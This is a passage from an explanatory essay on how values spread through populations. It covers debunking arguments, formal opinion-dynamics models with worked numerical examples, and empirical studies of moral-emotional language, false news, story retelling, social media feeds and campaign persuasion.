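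Several kinds of evidence could help separate these readings:

- **Quality:** if bad arguments about fairness persuade people as well as good ones, the appeal of the category is doing the work. If people reject the bad ones once they hear a rebuttal, the content matters.
- **Reflection:** opinions that win because they fit what people would endorse should keep their lead after people have had time and information to think.
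- **Benefit:** if an opinion serves its holders, people who adopt it should be better off by their own standards, allowing for other differences.
- **Different audiences:** in a community where the narrower group cares only about authority or purity, transmissibility predicts that binding arguments will win. If individualizing arguments still won there, the model would be missing part of their appeal.

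None of the polling studies does this. The result on immigrants' rights comes closest, because it suggests that people can abandon the better-supported opinion when they think it no longer serves them.

### Does a value's history give a reason to doubt it?

Someone who learns that a value spread because it was easy to accept may wonder whether to go on holding it. Philosophers discuss this under the name of debunking arguments, which try to undermine a belief by explaining where it came from. Applied to values that spread by copying, the argument runs:

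1. People hold a moral belief because it spread to them easily.
2. It would have spread just as easily if it had been false.
3. If so, the fact that many people hold it, or find it obvious, is no evidence that it is true.
4. People who have no other evidence for it should therefore stop being confident in it.

Even if the argument succeeds, the belief may still be true. A child who picks up a hatred of cruelty from her parents, for example, may be right about cruelty. The argument assumes moral realism, the view that moral beliefs can be true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Many debunkers use the argument against realism itself, saying that even if such truths existed, people would have no way of knowing them.

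The first premise doesn't apply to everything that people learn around others. *Is Morality a Gadget?* (Heyes, 2019) distinguishes between learning from other people, which means picking up what they know, and learning about them. A boy who copies his father's disapproval of bullying learns from his father. If he sees for himself what bullying does to a classmate, he learns about other people, and a history of copying can't explain what he learned.

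Most of the dispute concerns the second premise. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that societies with very different histories have converged on liberal values, and that the best explanation is that people have come to recognize liberalism as correct. Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, offers two other explanations: many people adopt liberal values because they stand to gain from them, and as societies grow richer, they suppress violence better and make it easier for people to empathize with one another, which encourages liberalism. Cofnas thinks neither process tracks moral truth, since in his view beliefs based on empathy have their own evolutionary explanation. He concludes that convergence on liberalism supports neither realism nor its opponents.

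Hanson suggests another such explanation in Overcoming Bias' *Morally Full Of Ourselves*. He thinks modern wealth may make people act as if they had high status, and that this widens their moral concern, among other effects. Such explanations are much easier to propose than to confirm. Cofnas accepts that evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs are speculative, but argues that a possible explanation is enough, because if people could have formed their beliefs without any moral facts, there is no need to suppose that such facts exist.

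Defenders of moral progress can accept much of the history but dispute what it implies. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argued that evolution did not leave people with a fixed, narrow morality. People tend to exclude outsiders when they face signs of threat, such as disease or conflict, and can become more inclusive when they are safe. They can also examine the moral rules they have inherited and change them for reasons unrelated to survival. On this view, peace and prosperity help people reason about morality, as good light helps them see. A judgement's dependence on such conditions is therefore no reason to distrust it.

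Cofnas could reply that safety might make people more liberal without making them better judges, and that calling the liberal judgement better assumes what the defenders need to prove. The defenders need a standard that doesn't already favour liberal conclusions, and consistency is one candidate. *The Cultural Evolution of Extended Benevolence* (2021) quotes Darwin's view that once people care about fellow citizens they have never met, only "an artificial barrier" keeps them from caring about people of all nations. Someone who accepts that concern for fellow citizens does need a reason to treat foreigners differently. But a person could also become consistent by caring less about distant fellow citizens, so consistency alone doesn't show that people should care more about foreigners.

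It is also hard to show that reasoning caused a particular change. In a survey of more than 300 animal rights protesters in 1988, 72% said things they had read were very important in drawing them into the movement. Arguments may have persuaded them, but the movement's literature was also full of pictures meant to shock, such as cats with electrodes in their heads. The pictures may have worked on people's empathy, or supplied facts that any good argument about animal experiments would need.

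The argument-advantage model only partly supports the second premise. It shows that an opinion could become common because one group refuses to listen to some kinds of argument, so popularity alone is poor evidence that an opinion is right. But it doesn't show whether the arguments themselves are good. A woman who learns that she came to support same-sex marriage because her friends dismissed every appeal to purity can still ask whether they were right to do so.

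## When a copying advantage decides the outcome in opinion models

According to the basic equation, a value with a copying advantage eventually spreads to the whole population, however small the advantage and however few people hold the value at first. But real people drop values, follow the crowd, refuse to listen to those they disagree with, and miss most of what others say. Researchers in opinion dynamics build models that include these behaviors. In some of these models the value with the advantage still wins, but in others it takes far longer or loses.

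### Chance

The voter model is one of the simplest models of opinion. At each step, a randomly chosen person adopts the opinion of one of their contacts. *Invasion Dynamics in the Biased Voter Process* (2022) uses a version in which r measures a new opinion's competitive advantage. The newcomer has an advantage when r is above 1, and neither opinion has one when r is 1. One opinion eventually spreads to everyone if each person can influence every other, directly or through other people.

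In terms of the basic equation, r is the ratio a/b, whereas the copying advantage is the difference a − b. Suppose that one person in a well-mixed population of N people holds a new value. Whenever the number of holders changes, it rises or falls by one, and a rise is r times as likely as a fall. This is like a gambler who starts with one coin and plays until he has lost it or won all N. The probability that the value takes over is

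(1 − 1/r) / (1 − r^−N)

A value with a copying advantage (r) of 1.05 that starts with one holder among 1,000 people has a 4.8% chance of taking over. With no advantage, the chance would be 0.1%. The advantage makes takeover 48 times as likely, but the value still disappears about 20 times out of 21. Most of the risk comes early, because the first change has a 49% chance of removing the only holder. If ten people hold the value at the start, its chance of taking over is 39%, and with fifty it is 91%.

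The basic equation predicts the same curve for any two values with the same copying advantage, but their chances of surviving can be very different. Suppose people switch to one value at a rate of 0.84 a year and back to its rival at 0.80. The copying advantage is the difference, 0.04, and r is the ratio, 1.05. If the rates are 0.06 and 0.02 instead, the copying advantage is still 0.04, but r is 3, and a value that starts with a single holder has a two in three chance of taking over.

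Chance also matters more in small groups, even when both values are common. From an even split, a value with an r of 1.05 wins 62% of the time among 20 people, 92% among 100, and almost always among 1,000. If a few admired people copy only one another and everyone else copies them, a large population can behave like a small one.

The chance that a value held by one person takes over also depends on how many contacts that person has, and on whether people copy their contacts or convert them. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (2007) compares the two processes on networks of 1,000 people with an average of eight contacts each. A randomly chosen person copies a contact in the voter model and converts one in the invasion process. When the value's advantage is small, it is twice as likely to take over in the voter model if it starts with someone who has 16 contacts rather than eight, because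 more people might copy that person. In the invasion process it is half as likely, because more people might convert that person.

*Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks* (2017) models a fitter opinion's advantage in two ways. Holders of that opinion are less likely to change their minds in the voter model and more likely to convert others in the invasion process. If everyone can influence everyone else, both advantages give the opinion the same probability of prevailing.

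A copying advantage may also affect only some people. *Maximizing the Probability of Fixation in the Positional Voter Model* (2022) examines which people the advantage should reach if it can reach only a limited number. If an r of 1.05 applies to a random fifth of a well-mixed population of 1,000, the average r is about 1.01, and the chance that a value spreads from one person to everyone is about 1%, compared with 4.8% when the advantage applies to the whole population.

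Bad luck at the start can't explain much about Middletown, where a quarter of the mothers already chose independence in 1924. It matters more for values that disappeared before anyone surveyed them. Some of those may have been easier to copy than the values that survived.

### Retention

The basic equation assumes that people give up a value only when somebody converts them to another. Suppose instead that holders convert people who have no value of this kind at a rate b, and drop the value of their own accord at a rate m. The share of holders then changes at a rate of

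dp/dt = b·p(1 − p) − m·p

If b is greater than m, the share of people who hold a value settles at 1 − m/b. With b = 0.5 and m = 0.4 per year, people keep a catchy value for two and a half years on average, and its share settles at 20%. A sticky value with b = 0.2 and m = 0.05 spreads less readily, but people keep it for 20 years on average, and its share settles at 75%.

If nobody can hold both values, the sticky value wins. Once it has reached 75%, only a quarter of the population is available to the catchy value. Each holder of the catchy value then makes 0.125 converts a year (0.5 × 0.25), too few to offset its dropout rate of 0.4 a year. If the catchy value has instead settled at 20%, each holder of the sticky value makes 0.16 converts a year. This exceeds its dropout rate of 0.05, so the sticky value spreads.

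This calculation assumes that people drop one value before they take up the other. If holders also convert each other directly, the catchy value can survive alongside the sticky one when its copying advantage is above about 0.37 a year, and it drives the sticky one out when the advantage is above 0.55. These thresholds are roughly nine and fourteen times the rate at which independence gained on strict obedience in Middletown. Even after the catchy value drives out its rival, it settles at only 20% of people, and the other 80% hold neither value.

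People do seem reluctant to give up what they already do. *Maintenance of prior behaviour can enhance cultural selection* reports that in experiments where people can copy others, invent something new or keep their earlier behaviour, they mostly keep it. This could help a better variant win eventually, because variants stay in use long enough for people to compare them. *Network connectivity dynamics affect the evolution of culturally transmitted variants* (Segovia Martín, Walker and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier study in which groups of eight played a drawing game in pairs. Players usually kept their own way of drawing something until they saw a better one, though a better drawing is easier to recognize than a better value.

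### Whether one number can predict the winner

With two values and fixed rates, the ratio b/m alone predicts which one wins, if people drop one value before adopting the other. Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson (2009), in *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique*, asked whether a single measure of success like this always exists, since people receive their genes once but can abandon an idea and learn it again later. They found that such a measure exists when people have many opportunities to learn, whether from parents, other adults or peers, but may be logically impossible when they have few.

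In a press release about the work, *Cultural evolution continues throughout life says new research theory*, Åblad (2009) adds that the ability to spread matters most when people have few opportunities to learn. This makes sense, because someone who drops a value can take it up again if they encounter it every week, but not if they encounter it only once.

A single score also fails if values beat one another in a circle, because no ranking can put each value above the one it beats. Suppose duty wins converts from pleasure, pleasure from ambition, and ambition from duty. If the three advantages are equal, the basic equation extended to three values predicts that their shares will rise and fall in turn. In a finite population, chance eventually removes one value, and this decides which of the other two wins. If duty disappears first, for example, pleasure beats ambition.

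Ramsey and De Block (2015), in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, list this kind of circularity among the main objections to cultural fitness, along with the objection that no single number can capture it. They defend the concept, partly by arguing that biological fitness has very similar problems. They also reject the complaint that culture has no clear generations, since researchers can instead measure how a variant's share changes over time.

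*Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* raises another difficulty, which is that when people influence each other, there is no simple way to count how many copies each has produced. For example, one researcher suggests an idea, a colleague drafts a paper about it, and the draft leads the first researcher to revise the idea, which changes how the colleague presents it. A mother and daughter who argue about obedience for years may influence each other in the same way. Researchers can still measure the share of people who hold a value in such cases, but not how successfully each holder has passed it on.

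Ramsey and De Block also quote the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who warned that it explains nothing to call the opening of Beethoven's Fifth a powerful meme only because it is common. The Middletown figure of 0.04 a year doesn't explain anything by itself either. To test whether copying caused the change, researchers would have to measure how often mothers converted one another and then check whether the result matched the surveys.

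### Conformity

A value can become dominant without any copying advantage if people conform. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, simulates diners choosing among five equally good restaurants. If the chance of choosing a restaurant is proportional to the number of people already there, the crowds are uneven, but the most popular restaurant changes during the evening. If diners favour crowded restaurants more than proportionally, one restaurant comes to dominate, even if the diners know nothing about the food.

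Conformity can also keep a preferred value from spreading. *Weak individual preferences stabilize culture* (Acerbi and de Courson, 2025), the published version of the work described earlier, presents a model with two variants. Each person looks at three others and adopts whichever variant most of them hold. If a share p of the population holds the preferred variant, the probability that at least two of the three hold it is 3p² − 2p³. Subtracting p gives the change due to conformity, p(1 − p)(2p − 1), so conformity lowers the preferred variant's share when it is below 50% and raises it when it is above 50%.

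People also switch to the preferred variant on their own with probability α at each step, so the total change is

Δp = p(1 − p)(2p − 1) + α(1 − p)

Setting this to zero gives two points at which the share stops changing before everyone holds the preferred variant:

p = (1 ± √(1 − 8α)) / 4

If α is greater than 1/8, there are no such points, and the preferred variant always takes over. If α is 0.05, the points are 5.6% and 44.4%. The preferred variant takes over if it starts above 44.4%, but ends up at 5.6% if it starts lower. Without conformity, the variant would spread from almost nobody to half the population in about 14 steps with the same preference.

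A slow change in what people prefer could therefore lead to a sudden change in what they do. As α rises from 0.05 to 0.12, the variant's stable minority grows only from 5.6% to 20%. Above 0.125, that minority is no longer stable and the variant spreads to everyone. This threshold would be lower if people conformed less strongly, and higher if they looked at more than three others.

The preference in this model is not a copying advantage, because people act on it without having met anyone who holds the variant. A copying advantage does worse under conformity. Adding the basic equation's term to the conformity term gives

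Δp = p(1 − p)[D(2p − 1) + s]

Here D is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1, and s is the value's copying advantage. The value spreads only if its starting share is above (1 − s/D)/2. If D is 1 and s is 0.05, it must start above 47.5%, and below that it disappears. A value held by only a few people can spread only if s is larger than D.

The Middletown figures limit how strong conformity could have been there relative to independence's copying advantage. If obedience and independence had been the only two values, independence would have started with about 36% of the mothers in 1924, and it could have gained ground only if its copying advantage was at least 29% as large as D. But mothers may have conformed to their friends rather than to the whole city, and independence could have been the majority value in some circles. New circumstances could also have persuaded mothers privately, which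 would work like α.

Acerbi and de Courson also modelled values that vary by degrees, such as how much obedience a parent expects. People move toward the average of the three people they observe. This narrows the differences between people without favouring either end of the scale, so any steady preference, however weak, decides the outcome. The result depends on conformists moving toward an average, because if they adopted the most common position instead, they could keep an existing majority in place.

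In the prestige model, some people attract more imitators but are no more likely than others to hold the preferred variant. The more influential these people are, the faster the preferred variant takes over. Their influence makes each variant's share of the population fluctuate more, and private preferences revive the preferred variant whenever it becomes rare. A value that has only a copying advantage can't recover once nobody holds it, so larger fluctuations make it more likely to die out.

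### Committed minorities

A few people who refuse to change their minds can defeat a value that spreads more easily than theirs. Suppose that a share c of the population is permanently committed to the weaker value, and that everyone else changes sides at the usual rates. If the rival value has a copying ratio of r, the weaker value takes over the whole population when

c ≥ 1 − 1/r

For an r of 1.05, this share is 4.8%, but for an r of 3 it is two-thirds of the population. With the earlier rates of 0.84 and 0.80, a committed 2% is enough to keep the weaker value at 42% of the population. Committed members never leave, so they keep making converts, and each convert converts others before changing back. If both sides have committed members, neither can win everyone.

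In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (2011), Xie and colleagues found a threshold even when neither opinion had an advantage. In their model, people can hold one opinion, the other, or both. A speaker voices an opinion to a listener. If the listener already holds it, both people drop any other opinion. Otherwise, the listener adds it. A committed minority never changes its opinion, and everyone else starts with the opposite one. When the minority is larger than about 10% of the population, it wins everyone over fairly quickly. Below that, the expected time to do so grows exponentially with population size, so in a large society the change would practically never happen.

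The threshold arises because people give up the majority opinion in two steps. After hearing the minority opinion once, a person holds both. They drop the majority opinion only after another exchange, as speaker or listener, with someone who shares the minority opinion, and a similar exchange about the majority opinion returns them to holding only the majority opinion. In the voter model, a single contact can be enough to change someone's opinion, so even one committed person would eventually convert everybody if neither opinion had an advantage.

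Centola and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They put people into ten online groups of 20 to 30 and repeatedly paired members to name a face, rewarding pairs who chose the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, members working with the researchers began to push for a different one. The new name generally took over when these members made up about 25% of the group or more, but not when they made up less.

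The two set-ups have different rules, so a higher threshold than the 10% in Xie's model isn't surprising. Neither figure is a good estimate for values. A name for a face is useless unless other people use it, whereas a parent can prize independence even if the neighbours don't, though they may disapprove.

### Values that need support from several people

Someone may need to hear about a demanding value from more than one person before adopting it. A woman whose friend becomes vegan may be curious, but she might consider doing the same only after a second friend does. Sociologists call this complex contagion.

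The outcome changes if people in the retention model adopt a value only after contact with two holders, which makes the first term b·p²(1 − p). With b = 0.5 and m = 0.05, a value that requires one contact grows from almost nothing to 90% of the population. One that requires two contacts reaches 89% if it starts above 11%, and otherwise disappears. If m rises to 0.2, a value that requires one contact settles at 60%, while one that requires two always dies out.

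The shape of the network can help a value pass this threshold. In *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010), Centola gave people "health buddies" on a website and recorded who registered for a health forum. Everyone in a trial had the same number of buddies, but some networks were clustered, meaning that a person's buddies tended to be connected to one another, and others had random links. About 54% of people in the clustered networks registered, compared with 38% in the random ones. In a clustered network, someone with one registered buddy is more likely to have a second.

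Random links would normally help spread something that people adopt after a single contact, because they carry it quickly to distant parts of the network. So a city full of loose acquaintances may spread a catchphrase well but a strict moral code poorly, and the code might do better in a close congregation. This is a guess, because the evidence comes from people registering for a forum, which is a smaller commitment than adopting a moral code.

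### People who don't meet, listen or notice

People with different values can't convert one another unless they meet. Segovia Martín and colleagues simulated groups in which everyone eventually meets everyone else, but the order of meetings differs between groups. In one group of eight, an idea could reach all eight people by the third round, while in another it could reach only four. The slower-mixing groups took longer to settle on one idea. Groups settled faster when people preferred better ideas, and more slowly when people had longer memories or preferred their own ideas. In the slower-mixing groups, better ideas spread in bursts as previously separate parts of the group came into contact. These delays were temporary because everyone eventually met.

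In bounded-confidence models, people respond only to opinions fairly close to their own. Deffuant and colleagues (2000), in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, placed opinions on a scale from 0 to 1. When two people meet, their opinions move closer if they differ by less than a set limit, and otherwise stay the same. If opinions start evenly spread, a limit of 0.5 leads to one shared opinion, but a limit of 0.2 typically leads to two separate camps.

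Between such camps, both conversion rates in the basic equation are zero, so neither value has a copying advantage, even if one would be far more persuasive to people who listened. Distance protects both camps equally here, whereas in the earlier model of persuasion and conservatism, closed minds protected one set of traits against the rest.

People in the middle can reconnect the two camps. Suppose people listen only to those whose opinions are within 0.25 of their own. Camps at 0.3 and 0.7 are then too far apart to influence each other directly, but both will listen to someone at 0.5. A strict father may ignore a neighbour who lets her children do as they like, but listen to one who insists on obedience at the dinner table and lets her son choose his career.

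In *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention* (2012), Weng and colleagues modelled social network users whose attention is limited to a list of recent messages, from which older ones drop off. Users sometimes post something new and otherwise pass on something from the list. No message is more appealing than another, but a few still become hugely popular while most soon vanish, as hashtags did on Twitter. The model is about sharing messages, not adopting values, but it shows that great popularity isn't evidence of an advantage.

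If people notice only a tenth of what others say about either of two values, both conversion rates fall to a tenth. With the earlier rates of 0.84 and 0.80, the copying advantage falls from 0.04 to 0.004, and the stronger value takes 1,150 years instead of 115 to spread from 1% to half the population. If people notice the weaker value 10% more often than the stronger one, its rate rises from 0.80 to 0.88, above the stronger value's 0.84, and it wins. When two values are almost equally persuasive, whoever controls what people see can determine which one wins.

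### Luck and quality in a music market

One society's history shows only one of the ways a contest between values could have gone. Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the same contest between songs several times in the Music Lab experiment, published as *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (2006). More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. Each of the others belonged to one of eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

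Downloads by people who couldn't see what others had chosen gave a rough measure of each song's appeal. When people could see the counts, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, and success was harder to predict. A song ranked 26th for appeal came first in one world and 40th in another. But the best songs rarely did very badly, and the worst rarely did very well.

Salganik and Watts (2008) then reversed the displayed rankings in *Leading the Herd Astray*, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. The very best songs gradually recovered because they were much more appealing than the others, but smaller differences in appeal often weren't enough to correct the false rankings.

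Jansson notes that random copying alone can produce the lopsided distribution of success seen in real pop charts, where successful albums are also hard to predict. He suggests treating random copying as the starting assumption in markets where people can see one another's choices. Researchers would then need evidence beyond a value's popularity to show that it had a copying advantage.

Luck may matter less for values than for song downloads, which are a matter of taste, cost almost nothing and commit nobody to anything. The experiment still suggests a way to test for a real advantage, by checking whether the same value wins in several separate populations. Obedience lost ground in both the United States and Britain, which is evidence against luck, though weaker than if the two countries didn't influence each other. The opposite trends in Australia and Pakistan suggest that any copying advantage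 of independence depends on local conditions.

The table collects the results for a value that spreads more easily than its rival. The figures come from the worked examples, so they depend on the assumptions in those examples.

| Condition | What happens to the better-copied value | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Large, well-mixed population, with both values already common | It wins | With r at 1.05 and an even split, it almost always wins among 1,000 people |
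| Small population | It wins more often than not, but luck matters | From the same start, it wins 62% of the time among 20 people |
| Only one holder at the start | It usually disappears | With r at 1.05, it has a 4.8% chance among 1,000 people |
| People keep the rival value for longer | It can lose | A catchy value needs a direct advantage above 0.37 a year to survive alongside a sticky one |
| Strong conformity | It loses if it starts too low | With s at 0.05 and D at 1, it must start above 47.5% |
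| Some people are permanently committed to the rival value | It loses if there are enough of them | With r at 1.05, a committed 4.8% is enough |
| Adoption takes two contacts | It disappears if it starts too low | With b at 0.5 and m at 0.05, it must start above 11% |
| Groups mix slowly | It is delayed | In one simulated group of eight, an idea could reach only four people by the third round |
| Each side ignores the other | It stops gaining converts | With a limit of 0.25, camps at 0.3 and 0.7 need people in between |
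| People notice little of what others say | It is delayed, or loses if the rival gets more notice | Going from 1% to 50% takes 1,150 years instead of 115 |

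## Whether messages that spread also change what people value

Social media companies record every share, so researchers know much more about what people pass on than about what they come to value. A value spreads through a message only if someone passes the message on, a reader accepts the value in it, and that reader keeps it. When a woman forwards an angry post about strict parents, that is only the first step. Her friends may already agree with her, scroll past the post, or agree for only a few hours.

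The same feature can make a message spread more but persuade less. Suppose that people share an angry message in favour of independence 20% more often than a calm one, but the anger makes readers a quarter less likely to be persuaded. The angry message would then make 90 converts for every 100 the calm one makes (100 × 1.2 × 0.75), so share counts alone would be misleading about which message converts more people.

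### Moral and emotional language

In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) examined 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted the words in each tweet that appeared on both a list of moral words and a list of emotional ones, such as "hate". Each additional such word was associated with 19% more retweets for gun control, 17% more for same-sex marriage and 24% more for climate change. These increases compound, so at the average of 20%, three such words are associated with 73% more retweets. Words on only one of the lists made less difference, and often none.

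Brady and colleagues measured only retweets, although their name for this effect, "moral contagion", suggests that people were catching morals from one another. The words generally increased retweets more among people who shared the writer's politics, and a retweet from someone who already agreed doesn't show a change in values. The multiplier for each word was 20% larger among political allies than among opponents for gun control, and 34% larger for climate change. There was no reliable difference for same-sex marriage.

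Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, reproduced these results from the original data, then tested six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words were associated with more sharing in only two. When they controlled for factors such as each tweeter's follower count, the association disappeared in the 172,697 tweets about COVID-19, but each moral-emotional word was still associated with 27% more sharing in the 39,068 tweets about the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 American election.

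They also counted how often the letters X, Y and Z appeared in each tweet. This deliberately absurd measure predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and on its own it was a better predictor than moral-emotional words in five. The letters themselves are unlikely to make people share a tweet, so they presumably correlated with something else that does, perhaps the tweet's length. The same might be true of moral-emotional words.

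Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, responded with a preregistered replication, meaning they published their plan before analysing the data. Among 849,266 messages, each moral-emotional word was associated with about 15% more sharing. They also combined 27 studies from five laboratories, covering 4.8 million messages. FORRT's *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, an entry in a record of replications, gives the published average as 13% per word, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 20%. The correlation therefore replicated, though it is smaller than the original study suggested.

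Experiments can settle what causes the sharing, which more correlations can't do. Brady and Van Bavel (2025) found that moral-emotional language made people more willing to share a message. But people also saw partisans who shared such messages as less open-minded and less worth talking to for anyone on the other side. The wording that helps a message spread may therefore make opponents less likely to accept it, as in the example of the angry and calm messages.

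Word lists detect moral content crudely, since they can't distinguish sincere language from sarcasm. In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, an unfinished project, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) used a language model to judge the tweets instead. Tweets with moral content were shared more in seven of the nine collections from the 2017 and 2021 studies, though not for same-sex marriage, one of the original topics. They report much larger effects than word lists give, but their word-list figures seem to mix two measures. The figure for gun control matches the 2017 result for purely moral words, while the one for COVID-19 matches the 2021 result for moral-emotional words.

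The effect also depends on the topic and the audience. On Chinese social media, *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed individuals, but that its effect weakened or reversed when the issue was how institutions were run. Ordinary users gained more from emotional language than verified accounts did. PsyPost's *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* reports that American liberals were less willing to share a message supporting abortion rights when it appealed to binding values such as loyalty or purity. Conservatives' willingness to share an anti-abortion message hardly depended on its moral language.

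When a message asks readers to act, researchers can compare how often people share it with how often they act on it. PsyPost's *Moral outrage spreads petitions online* reports on 1.2 million posts that linked to 24,785 petitions on Change.org. Outrage helped the posts spread but didn't always lead people to sign. Changing people's values should be harder than getting them to sign a petition, which takes a few seconds and commits them to very little.

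### True and false news

The largest differences in sharing come from research on news. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, collected about 126,000 cascades (a tweet and all its retweets) from 2006 to 2017, all about claims that at least one of six fact-checking organizations had investigated. People were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, even after controlling for the original author's follower count and activity. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

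A 70% difference in sharing can produce a much larger difference in reach. If each share of a true story leads, on average, to 0.5 further shares, the expected total, including the first share, is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2. If each share of a false story leads to 70% more further shares, or 0.85, the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.85), or about 6.7.

Vosoughi and colleagues also reported that false stories spread through longer chains of people, which suggested that falsehood spread differently from truth. Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, showed that this difference disappears when researchers compare cascades of equal size. False stories had longer chains because their cascades were bigger. Stanford News (2021) explains that if a true story and a false one each reached 100 people, nobody could tell them apart by the pattern of sharing.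 Juul and Ugander concluded that the two kinds of news probably spread by similar mechanisms and differed mainly in "basic infectiousness". This does not contradict the 70% figure, and it means that the simple models, in which ideas differ only in their rates of transmission, may describe this kind of sharing fairly well.

The chains are partly guesswork. Twitter recorded every retweet as if it came directly from the original author, so researchers had to infer who saw the story from whom. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, rebuilt more than 40,000 of the same cascades under different assumptions. For cascades of about 100 people or more, the new versions shared less than a fifth of their links with the original reconstruction. Measuring how often holders of a value convert other people poses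 the same problem, because it also requires knowing who influenced whom.

These results concern factual claims, and there are reasons to think values would spread differently. Vosoughi and colleagues compared the rumours with what about 5,000 users had seen in the previous 60 days, and found that the false ones were more novel. Replies to them also expressed more surprise. A false report can be surprising because someone can make it up, but few people would be surprised to hear a familiar value, such as that children should obey their parents. The sample of rumours is also unusual, because fact-checkers choose claims that have already attracted attention.

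### Retelling a story and sharing it

People also pass on values through stories, which they may have to retell from memory. In *Social transmission favours the 'morally good' over the 'merely arousing'*, Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2019) used transmission chains to test whether moral content survives retelling better than other content. Each story had two versions. In one story, a man called Nigel finds that his bicycle has a flat tyre. Someone slashed it in one version, and it ran over a thorn in the other.

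In one study, forty people in ten chains of four read ten stories and typed what they remembered for the next person. Stories with moral content were recalled no better than the others. A separate group had rated the stories for moral goodness and badness. Each extra point for goodness roughly doubled the odds that people would recall a story's details, while ratings for badness made no clear difference. In a second study, with 36 people in chains of three, each extra point for goodness raised the odds by about 50%. The researchers also measured how much people's palms sweated as they read, a sign of arousal, and found that more arousing stories were, if anything, recalled less accurately.

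On Twitter, by contrast, emotional moral words such as "hate" helped messages spread. The two findings are compatible because retelling a story depends on memory, while retweeting takes one click. A value that spreads well through bedtime stories may therefore spread poorly online. But people can remember a story about a generous neighbour without becoming more generous, so the St Andrews experiment doesn't measure acceptance either. Its samples were also small, and most participants were young women.

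In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, Acerbi (2022) compared retelling and sharing using the same three stories. He changed one detail in each to make it more negative, more threatening or more disgusting. In the retelling experiment, 1,080 British participants retold the stories in 360 chains of three. In the sharing experiment, 1,200 people said whether they would share the stories, either with friends or anonymously.

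Negative content did better in both experiments, and nearly doubled the odds that people would share a story. Threatening content did better only in retelling. Disgusting content had no advantage in either, and people who could share anonymously were less willing to pass it on, although Eriksson and Coultas had earlier found that disgust helped stories spread. Overall, participants were willing to share on 27% of occasions when they were anonymous and 18% when their friends would see. Acerbi suggests that reputation may explain part of this difference. People may keep quiet about a value they hold, or repeat one they don't, because of what their friends would think. However, the participants only said what they would do, and one story for each type of content is a narrow basis for general claims.

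### What feeds promote and what users want

Most people on social media see posts in an order chosen by an algorithm, which usually favours those likely to attract clicks, likes and replies. If people engaged most with the posts they valued, this ordering would help spread values they endorse. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this on Twitter. They showed 806 users both tweets the algorithm had picked for them and the most recent tweets from the accounts they followed, and asked the users what they thought of each tweet.

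Among political tweets, 62% of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52% of the recent ones. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's choices and 38% of the recent tweets. Users didn't prefer the algorithm's political tweets, which they said made them feel worse about their opponents. When the researchers ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and hostility fell, but users saw more tweets that agreed with them. So high engagement is poor evidence that people endorse a message, at least in politics. Asking users what they want to see is a better guide to what they would endorse on reflection than counting clicks, though still an imperfect one.

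Other experiments changed people's feeds to test whether their attitudes would change too. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). After ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, users who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. Exposure therefore affected users' feelings, but ten days is too short to show that anyone's values changed.

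*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer experiment, which assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithm moved towards conservative positions on several issues, including which policies mattered most and the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off did not move people back, probably in part because it had led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing in the chronological feed.

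Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side. An earlier experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 election and also found no significant effect on political attitudes. That experiment only tested switching the algorithm off, which had no effect in the X experiment either. Together, the experiments suggest that feeds can shift opinions on current issues without changing more basic loyalties.

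Feeds may also affect values by giving people a false idea of what others think. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote their posts, and compared the answers with readers' estimates. Readers overestimated the outrage. If the most shared posts make a severe value look more common than it is, conformists may adopt it even though no message has persuaded them.

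### How much persuasion lasts

Political campaigns provide better evidence about acceptance, because researchers can choose at random who receives a message. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own, covering methods such as leaflets, phone calls and doorstep visits. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Contact long before an election sometimes changed people's minds in the short term, but the effect faded before election day.

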